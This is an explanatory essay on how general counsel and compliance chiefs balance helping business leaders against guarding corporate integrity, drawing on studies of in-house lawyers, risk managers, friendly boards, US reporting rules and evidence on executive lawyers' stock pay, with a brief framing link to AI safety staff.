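# General counsel and compliance chiefs as business partners and guardians, and what their record implies for AI safety staff

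## What are the partner and guardian roles?

A general counsel is a company's most senior in-house lawyer. Many companies now prefer the title chief legal officer for the same job. The general counsel runs the legal department, advises the chief executive and the board of directors on the law, and takes part in almost anything large the company does, from acquisitions to arguments with regulators. A compliance chief has the narrower job of making sure that the company and its staff follow the law and the company's own rules. *The Domains of Corporate Counsel in an Era of Compliance* divides that job into handling violations (preventing, detecting and responding to them) and managing corporate ethics. Some compliance chiefs have law degrees, though they often do not act as lawyers in the job. At some companies, the general counsel holds both posts.

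Companies expect general counsel and compliance chiefs to help business leaders reach their commercial goals (the partner role) and also to protect the company's integrity, if necessary by objecting to what those same leaders want (the guardian role). The two roles are usually compatible. They conflict when leaders want something they should not have, and the officer who must object has spent years gaining influence by being helpful. Safety staff at AI developers face a similar choice about how useful to be to the teams that build and launch products, but they have only a short history to learn from, while lawyers and compliance officers have decades.

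### How in-house lawyers rose

The standing of in-house lawyers has risen and fallen over the history of the large corporation. It was low in the 1960s and 1970s, when they did routine work and ranked well below the partners of outside law firms. The Practice's *The In-House Counsel Movement* (2016), an article from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, compares the old name "house counsel" to "house pet". It dates the change to the 1980s, when general counsel at large US companies began to make a case for themselves. They first argued that outside firms had become very expensive, and that employed lawyers could do much of the work for less and check the bills for the rest. They then argued that their advice was also better because they knew the company's business. Their boldest argument was that insiders were well placed to guard the company's reputation and long-term values,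 even though the profession had always assumed that a lawyer whose only client is also the employer could not be very independent.

So the guardian claim began partly as an argument for status. That does not make it false, but general counsel themselves have made much of the case for it.

The campaign largely worked, at least at the top. General counsel at big companies now often advise the chief executive and the board where a senior law firm partner once did, and they sit in top management. In 2006 and 2007 the Harvard center gathered surveys and interviews from 166 chief legal officers of companies in the S&P 500 index. The median legal department had 35 lawyers, but some had more than 1,000 and others had outsourced nearly everything. Financial firms tended to have some of the largest departments, yet their general counsel were less likely than others to report directly to the chief executive.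 In-house lawyers had gained rank by 1995, even though Nelson and Nielsen (2000) report in *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* that their share of US lawyers fell from 11.3% in 1970 to 8.3% that year.

### From "is it legal?" to "is it right?"

Ben Heineman makes the fullest case for combining the two roles. He spent nearly twenty years at General Electric, where he built the legal department to the size of a large law firm, and became the movement's best-known figure. In *The General Counsel as Lawyer-Statesman* (2010), he argues that a company's purpose is high performance with high integrity, and that integrity covers more than obeying the law. A general counsel therefore has to ask first "is it legal?" and finally "is it right?". His examples include refusing to pay bribes even where no law forbids them, and building factories to world standards when local law would allow lower ones.

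Heineman (2016) argues in *The Inside Counsel Revolution* that companies deciding what is "right" should weigh their enlightened self-interest alongside their moral duties to other people. Anyone who thinks the two often conflict will find this a fairly undemanding version of ethics.

The question about right and wrong also creates the tension between the two roles. A lawyer can check legality at the end, from a finished document, but to ask whether the company should act at all, she needs to be involved while executives are still deciding. That means contributing to strategy, budgets and deals, which is the partner role. But a lawyer who has helped design a deal also wants it to happen, and the people she works for want it even more.

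In *The GC's Greatest Challenge* (2016), Heineman argues against splitting the roles and giving the guarding to somebody else. He describes two ways to fail. The yes-person goes along with the business and ends up legally or ethically compromised. The habitual naysayer is no longer included by executives and learns about decisions too late. He thinks one person can avoid both failures, and that each role makes the other more effective, because executives listen to a guardian who has helped them before. He adds that finance, human resources, compliance and risk staff face the same tension.

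In Heineman's account, the guardian role requires the general counsel to ask "Is it right?" but gives them no veto. The general counsel is one important voice of conscience among several executives, and the chief executive decides. If a plan is lawful, the general counsel should argue and then defer. If ordered to do something clearly illegal or highly unethical, or excluded from major decisions, the general counsel should be ready to resign.

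Heineman acknowledges that general counsel fear dismissal, stand to lose unvested stock, and face pressure from groups of executives in a hurry. He accepts that many have failed as guardians because they were so eager to be partners. His answer is a list of conditions, the most important of which is a chief executive who wants to hear independent views. That condition is awkward because the chief executive may be the person a guardian most needs to stop. The law professor John Coffee, whom Heineman cites as a critic, concludes from the same scandals that insiders will always be too exposed to pressure and reprisals. Heineman bases his view on long experience at one very large company and on reasoning from cases, and he offers no data on how often combining the two roles works.

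### Four jobs under one title

The role is difficult partly because "general counsel" covers several jobs at once. A general counsel advises directors and executives on the law, belongs to the senior executive team, runs a department with a budget and staff, and represents the company to outsiders, including the law firms it hires. Each job defines success differently. A general counsel may back a plan as an executive and have to judge it as legal adviser three months later, after asking the chief financial officer for department funding in the meantime. People who study the position often call it ambiguous because, although its power is clear, it's unclear how a general counsel should use that power when two of the jobs conflict. Some general counsel have also treated the managers around them as the client, losing sight of the fact that they work for the company.

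A bank's general counsel told Nelson and Nielsen that he spent 40% of his time managing the bank's legal position, 20% serving as chief compliance officer, 30% acting as what he called "consigliere" to senior management, and 10% practicing law. His example of consigliere work was persuading regulators that something they regarded as a violation was not one. He was therefore both the bank's compliance chief and its advocate against a finding of non-compliance.

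### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

Heineman describes what a general counsel ought to be, while Nelson and Nielsen asked in-house lawyers in the 1990s what they did. They interviewed 42 lawyers at 22 large companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, Chicago and New York, plus 12 managers who were not lawyers, all at one big financial company they called Alphacorp. Most of the lawyers were senior, with 19 heading their law departments and another 11 in top management. More than half worked in finance. Only about a third of the lawyers were chosen at random, so the percentages describe these 42 people and are at best suggestive about the profession.

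Nelson and Nielsen sorted the lawyers into three types:

- A *cop* gives legal advice only, actively polices the business, and makes no effort to sell the legal department to managers. Cops made up 17% of the sample.
- An *entrepreneur* advises on business decisions and does market the department, in the language of profit and added value. These were 33%.
- A *counsel* mixes legal advice with business and ethical judgment. This was the default category for anyone who did not clearly fit elsewhere, which partly explains why it took in 50%.

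Even the cop has less power than the name suggests. The model cop in the study, head of legal affairs at a chemical company, said he could tell executives that they were breaking the law and might go to prison, but he could not forbid them anything. The model entrepreneur, a general counsel under 40, became animated when he talked about the size of his deals and said he would be happy never to handle another investigation. He also described an older colleague who had become unpopular by acting as the company's conscience and whom senior management never considered for corporate secretary.

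Eighteen of the 42 lawyers said they marketed their services inside the company, and 13 of those (31% of the whole sample) said that doing so affected the advice they gave. This is important evidence on whether partnership weakens guarding, and the lawyers are unlikely to have overstated the effect because they were admitting it about themselves. But Nelson and Nielsen interpret the effect as making advice "more palatable", which could mean a friendlier memo or a weaker one, and they did not count how often each occurred. They also found that almost every lawyer could imagine going over management's head to stop a deal, but few could remember having done it.

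Managers at Alphacorp chose lawyers to suit their aims. One used a "hard-line" lawyer for a tense negotiation with another corporation and a "very soft" one for a friendly contract renewal. A second manager went to a lawyer whom the study calls Attorney X whenever he wanted "empowering" rather than "limiting" advice. Earlier legal advice had suggested that he couldn't have a subsidiary that behaved more aggressively than its wholesome parent company, but Attorney X found a way. In these stories, managers take their next problem to the lawyer who said yes last time, without pressuring any lawyer to say yes. Nelson and Nielsen conclude that lawyers who act as cops in such a company must change or fall behind.

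In a contrasting Alphacorp story, a mid-level executive thought the company should tell an outside firm that it was negotiating a deal with another corporation. The president of the subsidiary flatly refused. The executive went to a lawyer, who raised the point in a memo on related business, and the company eventually made the disclosure. The lawyer had the influence to act on the manager's scruple, which is close to what Heineman hopes for.

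The three types do not correspond neatly to partner and guardian, however. Heineman wants general counsel to give business advice, and he tells them to persuade executives that spending on legal work creates value. Under Nelson and Nielsen's criteria, his ideal guardian is therefore an entrepreneur, the same type as a lawyer who would approve anything. The typology covers how lawyers present themselves and what they advise on, so it cannot be used to identify which of them would have stopped a bad deal.

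### The company is the client

A general counsel works with the chief executive every day and usually depends on the chief executive's good opinion for the job. Under US rules, however, the client is the company, not the chief executive. Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which individual jurisdictions adopt with changes, provides that a lawyer who works for an organization represents the organization. When an employee's interests conflict with the company's, the lawyer has to make clear that the company is the client. *Materials for PLR Presentation* (Matthews and Rossi, 2026) reprints the rule with a script for interviews in internal investigations. The lawyer tells the employee that the conversation is confidential, that the confidentiality belongs to the company alone, and that the company may later choose to disclose what was said to the government.

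Rule 1.13 also covers wrongdoing. A lawyer must act in the company's best interest when the lawyer knows that someone in the company is breaking a legal obligation to it, or breaking the law in a way that others could attribute to it, and that substantial injury to the company is likely. The matter must relate to the lawyer's work. Normally the lawyer has to escalate the problem to a higher authority in the company and, if it is serious enough, to the highest, which according to the D.C. Bar is ordinarily the board of directors. If the board refuses to deal with a clear violation, and the lawyer reasonably believes that substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain, the model rule allows but does not require disclosure outside the company. The District of Columbia left that permission out of its version.

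After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress added a federal duty to report. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Rules of professional responsibility for attorneys* (2002), gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, 180 days to write reporting rules for lawyers who practice before it on behalf of companies that issue securities. The SEC issued Part 205, set out in its *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003). Its threshold for reporting is lower than Rule 1.13's. A lawyer must report even without knowing of a violation if there is credible evidence so strong that a prudent and competent lawyer could not reasonably avoid concluding that a material violation was likely.

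The lawyer takes that evidence to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must investigate and, unless the investigation finds no violation, take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly. If no adequate response comes within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. Lawyers who expect the first step to be futile may skip it. A junior lawyer whose supervisor is a lawyer below the chief legal officer can satisfy the rule by telling that supervisor. Lawyers who break the rule risk civil penalties and a ban on practicing before the SEC.

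Telling the regulator is again optional. Part 205 permits a lawyer to reveal confidences to the SEC to prevent serious financial harm to the company or its investors, among other reasons. The commission had originally proposed requiring a "noisy withdrawal," in which a lawyer who got no proper response would quit and notify the SEC. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) explains that this proposal drew heavy comment, and that the commission postponed a decision on it and adopted the rest. The federal duty to report therefore extends only as far as the company's board.

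These rules do not bind a compliance chief who is not acting as a lawyer. Rule 1.13 applies to lawyers who represent an organization. The SEC states that its rule covers only people who provide legal services within an attorney-client relationship, not licensed lawyers in other jobs. A compliance chief who has a law license and sees the same incriminating email as the general counsel could therefore have no duty under either rule to show it to the board. Any such duty has to come from another source, such as industry regulation, an employment contract or company policy.

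### One deal, seen from both roles

In an invented case, a listed company that sells patient-monitoring software is close to signing a $40 million contract with a group of hospitals, five days before the end of the quarter. The hospitals' lawyers want unlimited damages if patient records leak. The head of sales would agree to any terms, but the general counsel offers to cap damages at three times the annual fee, backed by insurance, and the hospitals accept. The clause does both partner and guardian work, because it saves the deal and keeps a single leak from ruining the company. Meanwhile, the compliance chief notices that a consultant wants 4% for introducing the two sides, and asks who owns the consultancy. The check finds nothing. The two roles still agree, but the guardian work has visibly taken two days and annoyed the sales team.

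Then a lawyer who reports to the general counsel finds an email in which the head of sales promises the hospitals a full refund if they cancel within six months. The contract does not mention the refund. Because of that promise, the company probably cannot count the $40 million as this quarter's revenue, and if the email stays hidden, investors will see a better quarter than the company had. A good partner suggests either getting the hospitals to give up the promise or writing it into the contract and reporting the revenue later. If the chief executive accepts either option, there is no conflict, though the company may have a bad quarter.

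The two roles conflict if the chief executive wants the email to disappear. The staff lawyer has to report the evidence to the general counsel, who has to investigate and press for a proper response. If there is no proper response, the staff lawyer must take the evidence to the audit committee, whatever the chief executive wants. If the email had reached only the compliance chief, through an employee hotline, neither Rule 1.13 nor Part 205 would have required that officer to act on it.

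Now suppose there was no email, but the software has a rare fault that delays an alarm. The company lawfully discloses the fault in an appendix that no nurse will read. The general counsel asks whether this is right, argues for a plain warning on the first screen, and loses. No one has broken the law, so neither rule requires the general counsel to go to the board. The commentary to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* lets a lawyer raise important matters with the board anyway, but Heineman advises that when a plan is lawful, the general counsel should speak up and then defer to the chief executive. How hard the general counsel argues, and whether they read the appendix at all, depends on character and habit. Someone who has spent the week rescuing the contract may not be looking closely.

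## Why would a guardian try to be useful first?

The general counsel who rescued the hospital contract saw it in time to act. A stricter colleague who stayed out of sales work might not have read it until both sides had signed, and might have learned of the refund promise from the auditors a year later. The case for working closely with the business starts with the fact that guardians can stop only what they know about, and much of what they know comes from people who could have kept it to themselves.

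Those people often have reasons to keep quiet, even when they mean no harm. A manager who expects a question to delay the work by two weeks will put it off, word it so that it barely needs an answer, or ask somebody else. If the guardian solved the manager's last three problems, the manager may bring the fourth early, while it is still a paragraph in a planning document. In the first week of a project, a designer can move a safety warning to the opening screen in an afternoon. By launch week the company has printed manuals, trained its sales staff and given customers a date, so anyone who objects is asking executives to accept a public embarrassment. Early advice also suits guardians with little formal power, because it requires none.

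Compliance chiefs need this goodwill more than lawyers do, because executives need a lawyer to close an acquisition whether or not they like lawyers. In *Legitimating the legitimate*, Treviño and colleagues (2014) studied ethics and compliance officers and built an explanation from what they found. Companies had hired most of the officers to answer outside doubts about the company's legitimacy, but the officers then faced serious doubts inside the company about their own legitimacy. Favorable conditions could ease the problem.

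Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, attributes the difficulty to a common view of business as rational and focused on profit. In the University of Kansas' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017), she says some managers find ethical questions harder to talk about and easier to ignore. She also says compliance officers struggle to show results. For example, a rise in calls to an ethics hotline might mean the program is working, or that more people are misbehaving.

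*Growth through ethical identity work* (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same team, drew mainly on interviews with these officers. It found them torn between personal and impersonal ways of dealing with colleagues. The officers' job is to impose ethical expectations on other people. The study found that those people see the officers as a threat, and that the officers feel threatened in return.

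This is decent evidence that guardians have trouble getting access. But most of it comes from guardians themselves, and people in an unpopular job may overstate how unfairly others treat them. It also doesn't show whether officers who win acceptance go on to stop more wrongdoing.

### What influential risk managers did

The closest fieldwork on how guardians gain influence is about risk managers, who work out what could go wrong with a company's plans. Like compliance chiefs, they need cooperation from people who would rather get on with their work.

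*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years. Earlier research had attributed such experts' influence to their place in the hierarchy and their personal connections. Hall and colleagues add "toolmaking", the way risk managers adopt, use and rework tools as they deal with decision makers.

*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), a shorter account for managers by the same researchers, calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had equal influence on paper, but in practice Saxon's group took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's group went largely unnoticed outside its own specialties. Saxon's risk managers kept looking for important issues to which they could apply their expertise, and they built tools, such as quarterly risk reports, to spread that expertise.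 They used business managers' ideas and made sure everyone could understand the findings, but they kept control of how the tools worked. That control matters for a guardian because a business team that can redesign a risk report can also remove the parts it dislikes.

CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes related research on a risk manager at an unnamed British bank who began as a box-ticker and changed her role over about a decade. At a key moment, she sent 10,000 booklets around the bank, presenting her department's view of risk as a central view for the whole organization. All of this shows how experts get noticed, but a risk manager could be noticed everywhere and still approve a ruinous strategy, so a guardian needs more than influence.

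*The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* (Mikes, 2014) traces the careers of two risk chiefs, one at a Canadian power utility given the pseudonym Electroworks and the other at a family-owned toymaker called Magic Toys in the paper. Mikes conducted 25 interviews at the utility and 44 at the toymaker. Both men refused the job at first. Robert Lewis, at the utility, already ran internal audit and saw a conflict of interest. Carl Hirschman, at the toymaker, said he had no patience for compliance and accepted only when the chief financial officer let him concentrate on creating value.

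Lewis's team ran workshops in which managers picked the eight to ten worst risks from a list of 60 or 70, argued about them, and voted anonymously on how bad each would be and how well the company controlled it. The team had planned 12 workshops a year, but executives liked them so much that one year it held 60. The man who ran the sessions said his role was "to help executives tell their bosses about the risks they faced". Managers also had a practical reason to be frank. The utility came to rank engineers' spending proposals by how much risk each would remove per dollar, so admitting to a danger could help win the money to fix it.

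Hirschman's experience supports the point about timing. His first attempt at scenario planning borrowed four global scenarios from the World Economic Forum and produced a report that nobody used. He then let managers build scenarios from their own worries, and ended each session with an agreement on who would do what by when. Eventually 23 sessions fed into 21 three-year business plans. Some business heads held the session before they started planning, and others used it to test a plan they had already written. Managers also began to bring him news unprompted. After events like the Icelandic ash cloud or the tsunami in Japan, he said, at least fifteen people would email to ask whether he had the risk in his database.

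Both men reported to the board twice a year, so neither relied on goodwill alone. When one manager asked to send an update after Christmas, Hirschman agreed, but mentioned that missing the board's deadline would suggest the manager wasn't in control of the risk. The manager spent three hours of the holiday filling in templates. Hirschman's report also had a section for his own opinions. In one edition he warned that the company might miss its targets for the first time since 2005. The chief financial officer phoned to say that the target of 11% sales growth was not in jeopardy, and Hirschman replied that consumer sales had grown only 8% so far. The chief financial officer still disagreed but let him send the warning to the board.

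A friendly risk chief did tell the directors something that a senior executive didn't want them to hear. But the executive could apparently have held the warning back, and it concerned a sales forecast, so nobody risked losing a career or going to prison over it.

Lewis handled his conflict of interest by keeping the workshop records away from internal audit. He was the only person who worked on both, and he wore a labeled baseball cap in meetings to show which job he was doing. The arrangement probably made managers more candid, but what the workshop staff learned was not supposed to reach internal audit, which is a problem if they learn about misconduct.

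Mikes thinks these two risk officers succeeded because they kept balancing distance from the business against involvement in it, without becoming either enforcers or business partners. They did so with one or two full-time staff and little formal authority. When Lewis retired in 2012, his successor, whom she calls Larry White, reported to the treasurer instead of the chief executive. White considered this healthy. Managers came to him because the chief executive asked them how their plans might go wrong and suggested they get his help, so the arrangement depends on the chief executive continuing to ask.

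Mikes chose these companies because their risk staff had succeeded, so her study cannot show how many equally humble risk officers failed. She also relies heavily on the risk officers' own accounts of their work. Some of what made the workshops popular could also weaken them as a safeguard. At the utility, the chief financial officer defined the scale for financial damage and the chief regulatory officer defined the scale for regulatory damage. This made executives trust the scores more, but it also meant that they helped decide what counted as serious.

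### Why a chief executive tells a strict monitor less

Economists have made the argument from access precise by studying boards of directors, which also have to help management and check it. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, model a chief executive deciding how much to tell the board. "Friendly" here means less independent of management. The reasoning, which Adams restates in later work, goes as follows:

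1. The chief executive knows things about the company that directors cannot learn from public sources.
2. Directors give better advice when they have this information, so the chief executive has a reason to share it.
3. Directors who have the information also monitor the chief executive more intensively.
4. The chief executive therefore weighs better advice against closer scrutiny. With a very independent board the scrutiny is the bigger consideration, and the chief executive says less.
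5. Owners may then do better with a friendlier board, provided that they gain more from well-informed decisions than they lose from softer monitoring.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A board's strictness is the chance that it overrules the chief executive's pet plan when it knows the facts. A board that lacks the facts overrules half as often. The chief executive loses 10 points when overruled and gains 3 points from the good advice an informed board can give. The chief executive is therefore no worse off sharing the facts if 10 × (strictness ÷ 2) is at most 3, so if strictness is at most 0.6. The owners gain 10 points from informed advice and 8 points whenever the board overrules the plan.

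| Board's strictness | Does the chief executive share? | Owners' gain from advice | Owners' gain from overruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | 10 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | 12.4 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 10 | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | 14.8 |
| 1.0 | No | 0 | 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 | 4.0 |

Owners do best with the strictest board that the chief executive will still confide in. That board overrules 60% of bad plans, compared with 50% for the toughest board, because it knows about more of them. Adams and Ferreira similarly argue that a board's advisory role improves its monitoring by getting the chief executive to talk, so they think a company should not leave the advising to management consultants.

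The result depends on the advice being valuable. Suppose it is worth only 1 point to the owners and half a point to the chief executive. The chief executive will then confide only in a board with a strictness of 0.1 or less. Such a board gives the owners 1.8 points in total, while the toughest board still gives them 4, even though the chief executive tells it nothing. When the directors' advice is worth this little, the owners should choose the tough board.

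Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, tested whether real boards behave this way by surveying all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of Sweden's publicly traded companies; 502 directors and 126 chief executives replied. Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed by management. Directors who spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy said they took less part in board discussions. The two roles had only a weak negative correlation (about -0.11), so many directors apparently do a fair amount of both.

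The survey measures how informed directors feel, and a director who has heard only the appealing half of the story may feel very well informed. The causation could also be reversed if chief executives seek advice from directors who already know the business. Adams herself warns that surveys capture beliefs, not necessarily actions.

Share prices give a less subjective test. Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions*, used social ties between chief executives and directors as a sign of friendliness, and looked at how buyers' shares moved when takeovers were announced. Buyers with friendlier boards did better when the board's advice was potentially valuable, but worse when the company had more need of monitoring. This result fits the model's prediction and goes against any general rule that friendly monitors are good or bad. It doesn't rule out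 the less flattering explanation in *External Networking*, that powerful chief executives may bring in directors they know in order to weaken future monitoring.

The argument is weaker for compliance chiefs and general counsel because they are employees. Shareholders vote on directors, but the chief executive often has a large say in who becomes general counsel or compliance chief. In the example above, the chief executive would prefer a monitor with a strictness of zero, who gives good advice and never interferes, and the owners would then get 10 points instead of 14.8. So even if owners benefit from some friendliness, the person doing the hiring may want more of it than is good for the owners.

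An employee also cannot overrule the chief executive, who may be able to dismiss them. An employee can therefore be strict mostly by being willing to argue and escalate. US securities rules require some of this strictness of lawyers, who must report evidence of violations up to the board. By Adams and Ferreira's logic, the same rules give executives a reason to tell their lawyers less.

The model also helps explain why compliance officers have more trouble than general counsel getting access to executives. A general counsel offers help that executives badly want, and gets information in return. If executives see little use for a compliance chief's advice, they have little reason to confide in that person, however friendly.

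Employees have one advantage over directors in that they don't have to wait for the chief executive to tell them things. They can read contracts and invoices, talk to junior staff and take calls from a hotline. A compliance chief with a firm right to see the files has less need to be liked. The case for closeness is therefore strongest at companies where people share information mainly as a favor, and giving guardians better access to records would be another way to keep them informed.

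### Multiplying the chances

Adams and Ferreira's comparison takes each board's friendliness as given. People who work together for years tend to become friendlier, and the risk is that they object less. A simple product sets that risk against the benefits of access:

**chance of stopping a harmful project = chance of seeing it × chance of objecting × chance of being heeded**

A guardian's chance of stopping a harmful project is the product of three numbers: the chance that the guardian sees the project, the chance that the guardian objects after seeing it, and the chance that leaders change course after an objection. Suppose an outsider, meaning a guardian who keeps away from the business, sees 40% of harmful projects, objects to 90% of those, and persuades leaders 40% of the time. The outsider stops 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 14.4% of harmful projects. If a partner sees 80%, objects to 70% of those,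 and persuades leaders 60% of the time, the partner stops 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 33.6%. That is more than twice as many, even though the partner is less likely to object after seeing a harmful project.

These numbers are invented, but they show how far closeness can make up for timidity. The partner sees twice as much as the outsider and is 1.5 times as persuasive, which together give a threefold advantage. The outsider's chance of objecting is 0.9, so the partner stays ahead unless their own chance falls below a third of that, or 0.30. Below that, the company would be better off with the unpopular outsider.

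The break-even point depends heavily on how large the partner's advantage is. If closeness made the guardian only 20% more likely to see a project and 20% more likely to prevail, the break-even point would rise from 0.30 to about 0.63. A partner who objects 70% of the time would then be barely ahead. Defending the partner role therefore requires showing both that it brings a lot of access and that the guardian remains willing to object. *Erosion* here means a fall, caused by the partner role itself, in a guardian's willingness or ability to notice, object or escalate. The lawyers who told Nelson and Nielsen that selling their services affected their advice may have been describing some of this erosion.

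Guardians who act as business partners will find it hard to tell whether they are becoming less willing to object. They can see their access grow as they are invited to more meetings and shown drafts earlier. But the objections they don't raise leave no record, and staying quiet may feel like good judgment at the time.

The chances in this product may also be linked, so raising one could lower another. If the partner starts objecting to 90% of the harmful projects instead of 70%, executives may tire of the objections and listen 45% of the time instead of 60%. The result is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.324, slightly below the earlier 0.336. This is a legitimate reason to object selectively, but it is also a convenient excuse for avoiding conflict, particularly when advisers are competing for executives' attention in what the legal scholar Richard Moorhead calls a "tournament of influence". Closeness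 to the business could even reduce what the guardian sees, since closing deals takes time away from looking for problems.

Some effects of closeness don't enter the product. A partner who improves a plan in its first week prevents harm without objecting to anything, which favors closeness. But a partner may also help a harmful project succeed, or make it look respectable by working on it, and a strict outsider may deter some people from proposing such projects at all.

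A further problem is that averages hide which projects a guardian lets through, so judging guardians by how many projects they stop can lead to promoting the one who prevents less harm. Suppose there are ten harmful projects, nine of them small and one 100 times as damaging as each of the others. The partner objects to 75% of the small ones they see, where little is at stake for anyone, but has only a 25% chance of objecting to the large one, which the chief executive loves. The partner's average is still 70%. If the outsider treats every project alike and the other chances stay as they were, the partner will stop about 3.4 of the ten projects and the outsider about 1.4. Yet if each small project counts as one unit of harm, the outsider will prevent slightly more harm, 15.7 units against the partner's 15.2.

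## Do general counsel in top management prevent wrongdoing, and does their pay matter?

A general counsel can become a worse guardian just by running short of time, without becoming any less courageous. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure and reward. Employees shift their effort to the rewarded tasks, even if they aren't greedy or dishonest. Their time is limited, so when the reward for one task rises, they give up more by spending an hour on another.

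Suppose a general counsel has ten hours a week left after her required work, and splits them between helping with deals and looking for misconduct. The first hour on either task is worth 10 points to her, the second 9, the third 8 and so on, because she does the most useful things first. She therefore spends five hours on each. Then the company gives her stock options, which make every hour on deals worth 4 points more to her. If she still picks the most valuable hours, she spends seven on deals and three on misconduct. She spends less time looking for misconduct even though she values it as much as before and nobody has asked her to do less.

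Now suppose she also signs regulatory filings, and a false one could end her career. Checking them may be worth 30 points an hour to her, so she will do it no matter how much she could earn from deals. The theory therefore predicts that stock pay will lead general counsel to spend less time on guarding that nobody can easily check, but not on the filings they sign.

Equity incentives (pay whose value rises with the company's share price) complicate this a little. A fraud that comes to light sharply lowers the share price, so a lawyer who owns shares has a reason to prevent it. But a good deal can raise the price this year, while preventing a fraud has no visible effect, and an undiscovered fraud may even hold the price up. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

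### Companies that hired an executive lawyer

*Executive Lawyers* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2016), the most thorough test, followed companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US listed companies, from 1995 to 2012. It defined an "executive lawyer" as a general counsel who was among the company's best-paid officers and stayed there for at least three years. The share of companies with one rose from 33% to 44%. Executive lawyers earned about 37% as much as their chief executives. A 1% rise in the share price made the average executive lawyer $55,000 richer, compared with $865,000 for the chief executive. About a third of the lawyers had no recorded equity incentive.

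Morse and colleagues divided failures into two kinds. Compliance failures were accounting misstatements and insider trading by executives that the SEC pursued, both areas in which general counsel sign forms. Monitoring failures were shareholder class actions alleging securities fraud, and lawsuits of any sort, from patents to personal injury, that ended in a payment.

They then compared 536 companies that hired an executive lawyer from outside with 792 that had none. They matched the companies by year, broad industry and how likely each was to hire such a lawyer, estimated from things like size, debt, profits and past fraud. For each company they compared the two years before the hire with the two years after it, leaving out the year of the hire. If breaches fell by more at the hiring companies than at the matched ones, they credited the difference to the lawyer.

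| Type of breach | Companies affected per year before the hire | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SEC accounting cases | 3.3% | 44–51% |
| SEC insider trading cases | 1.5% | 47–60% |
| Securities fraud class actions | 5.4% | 31–32% |
| Lawsuits of any kind that ended in a payment | 7.8% | 33–34% |

On average, compliance breaches fell by 50% and monitoring breaches by 32%. Breaches were rare to begin with, so the drop in compliance breaches meant that about three fewer companies in every 100 had an SEC accounting case over the two years. Some of the apparent gain in monitoring comes from scandals that Morse and colleagues had already counted under compliance. When they removed the fraud suits that coincided with an SEC accounting case, the remaining reduction in monitoring breaches was no longer statistically significant.

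The reduction in accounting cases was much larger at companies where institutional investors held relatively few shares. This makes sense if a lawyer helps most where others are not monitoring the company, although the insider trading results fit this pattern less closely.

A second test used general counsel who moved between companies. If the person matters, a company's record should change when it changes general counsel. Across all the outcomes, the identity of the general counsel explained about half as much of the variation as that of the chief executive, and it mattered more for compliance and monitoring than for business growth. Lawyers who move may be unusually good or bad, but the hiring comparison has different weaknesses, so the agreement between the two tests strengthens the evidence.

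### How stock pay changed the result

The effect of pay is harder to test, because companies do not grant stock at random. A company that plans to grow fast may pay all its executives in stock and also attract more lawsuits. Lawsuits would then rise with the general counsel's stock pay even if that pay did not change how she did her job.

Morse and colleagues dealt with this by comparing lawyers hired from law firms with lawyers hired from other companies. They assumed that someone fresh from a law firm responds less to being paid in stock, at least at first, because her reputation rests on legal work, her training has made her cautious, and she does not yet know the business well enough to add much to its strategy. They cite the sociologist Jean Wallace, who found that lawyers in companies were less committed to the legal profession than lawyers in law firms.

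An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Among companies whose lawyer came from a law firm, those that give large stock packages face one more fraud suit per 100 companies than those that give small ones. Among companies whose lawyer came from another company, the difference is three. The extra suit in the law-firm group probably reflects the sort of company that pays in stock, which should also account for one of the three in the other group. The remaining two are the estimated effect of the pay. The estimate is wrong if stock pay is more dangerous for some unrelated reason at companies that recruit from other companies. To reduce that risk, the researchers matched the two groups of companies on their characteristics, and in some tests they also allowed for the chief executive's equity incentive.

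The results, from 414 hires, fit the theory fairly well. Morse and colleagues found that, for lawyers hired from other companies, a stock package one standard deviation larger than average went with a 1.3-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance of a securities fraud suit. They found no such link with SEC accounting cases or insider trading. A package that much larger gained about $22,000 more than an average one for each 1% rise in the share price at the time of the hire, and about $60,000 more two years later.

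Large stock packages cancel nearly four fifths of the reduction in fraud that an executive lawyer typically brings. Out of 1,000 companies, 54 a year had a securities fraud suit before hiring an executive lawyer. The typical executive lawyer brings that down by 17, to 37, but a large stock package adds back 13, for a total of 50. In the paper's own percentages, the reduction shrinks from 31.4% to 6.6%. The paper's abstract makes the effect of stock pay look much smaller by describing highly incentivized lawyers as preventing 25% fewer breaches than an executive lawyer typically does. Thirteen is about 25% of the original 54 companies, but the relevant comparison is with the 17 that the typical lawyer keeps from being sued.

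An earlier draft, *Executive Gatekeepers* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2015), put the loss at 67% of the benefit, or 89.9% in a stricter test. It estimated a rise of 1.4 points in the chance of a suit, almost the same as the later paper's 1.3. The percentages differ because the draft expressed that rise as a share of what the lawyer prevents, while the later paper expressed it as a share of the original fraud rate. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* keeps the 25% figure.

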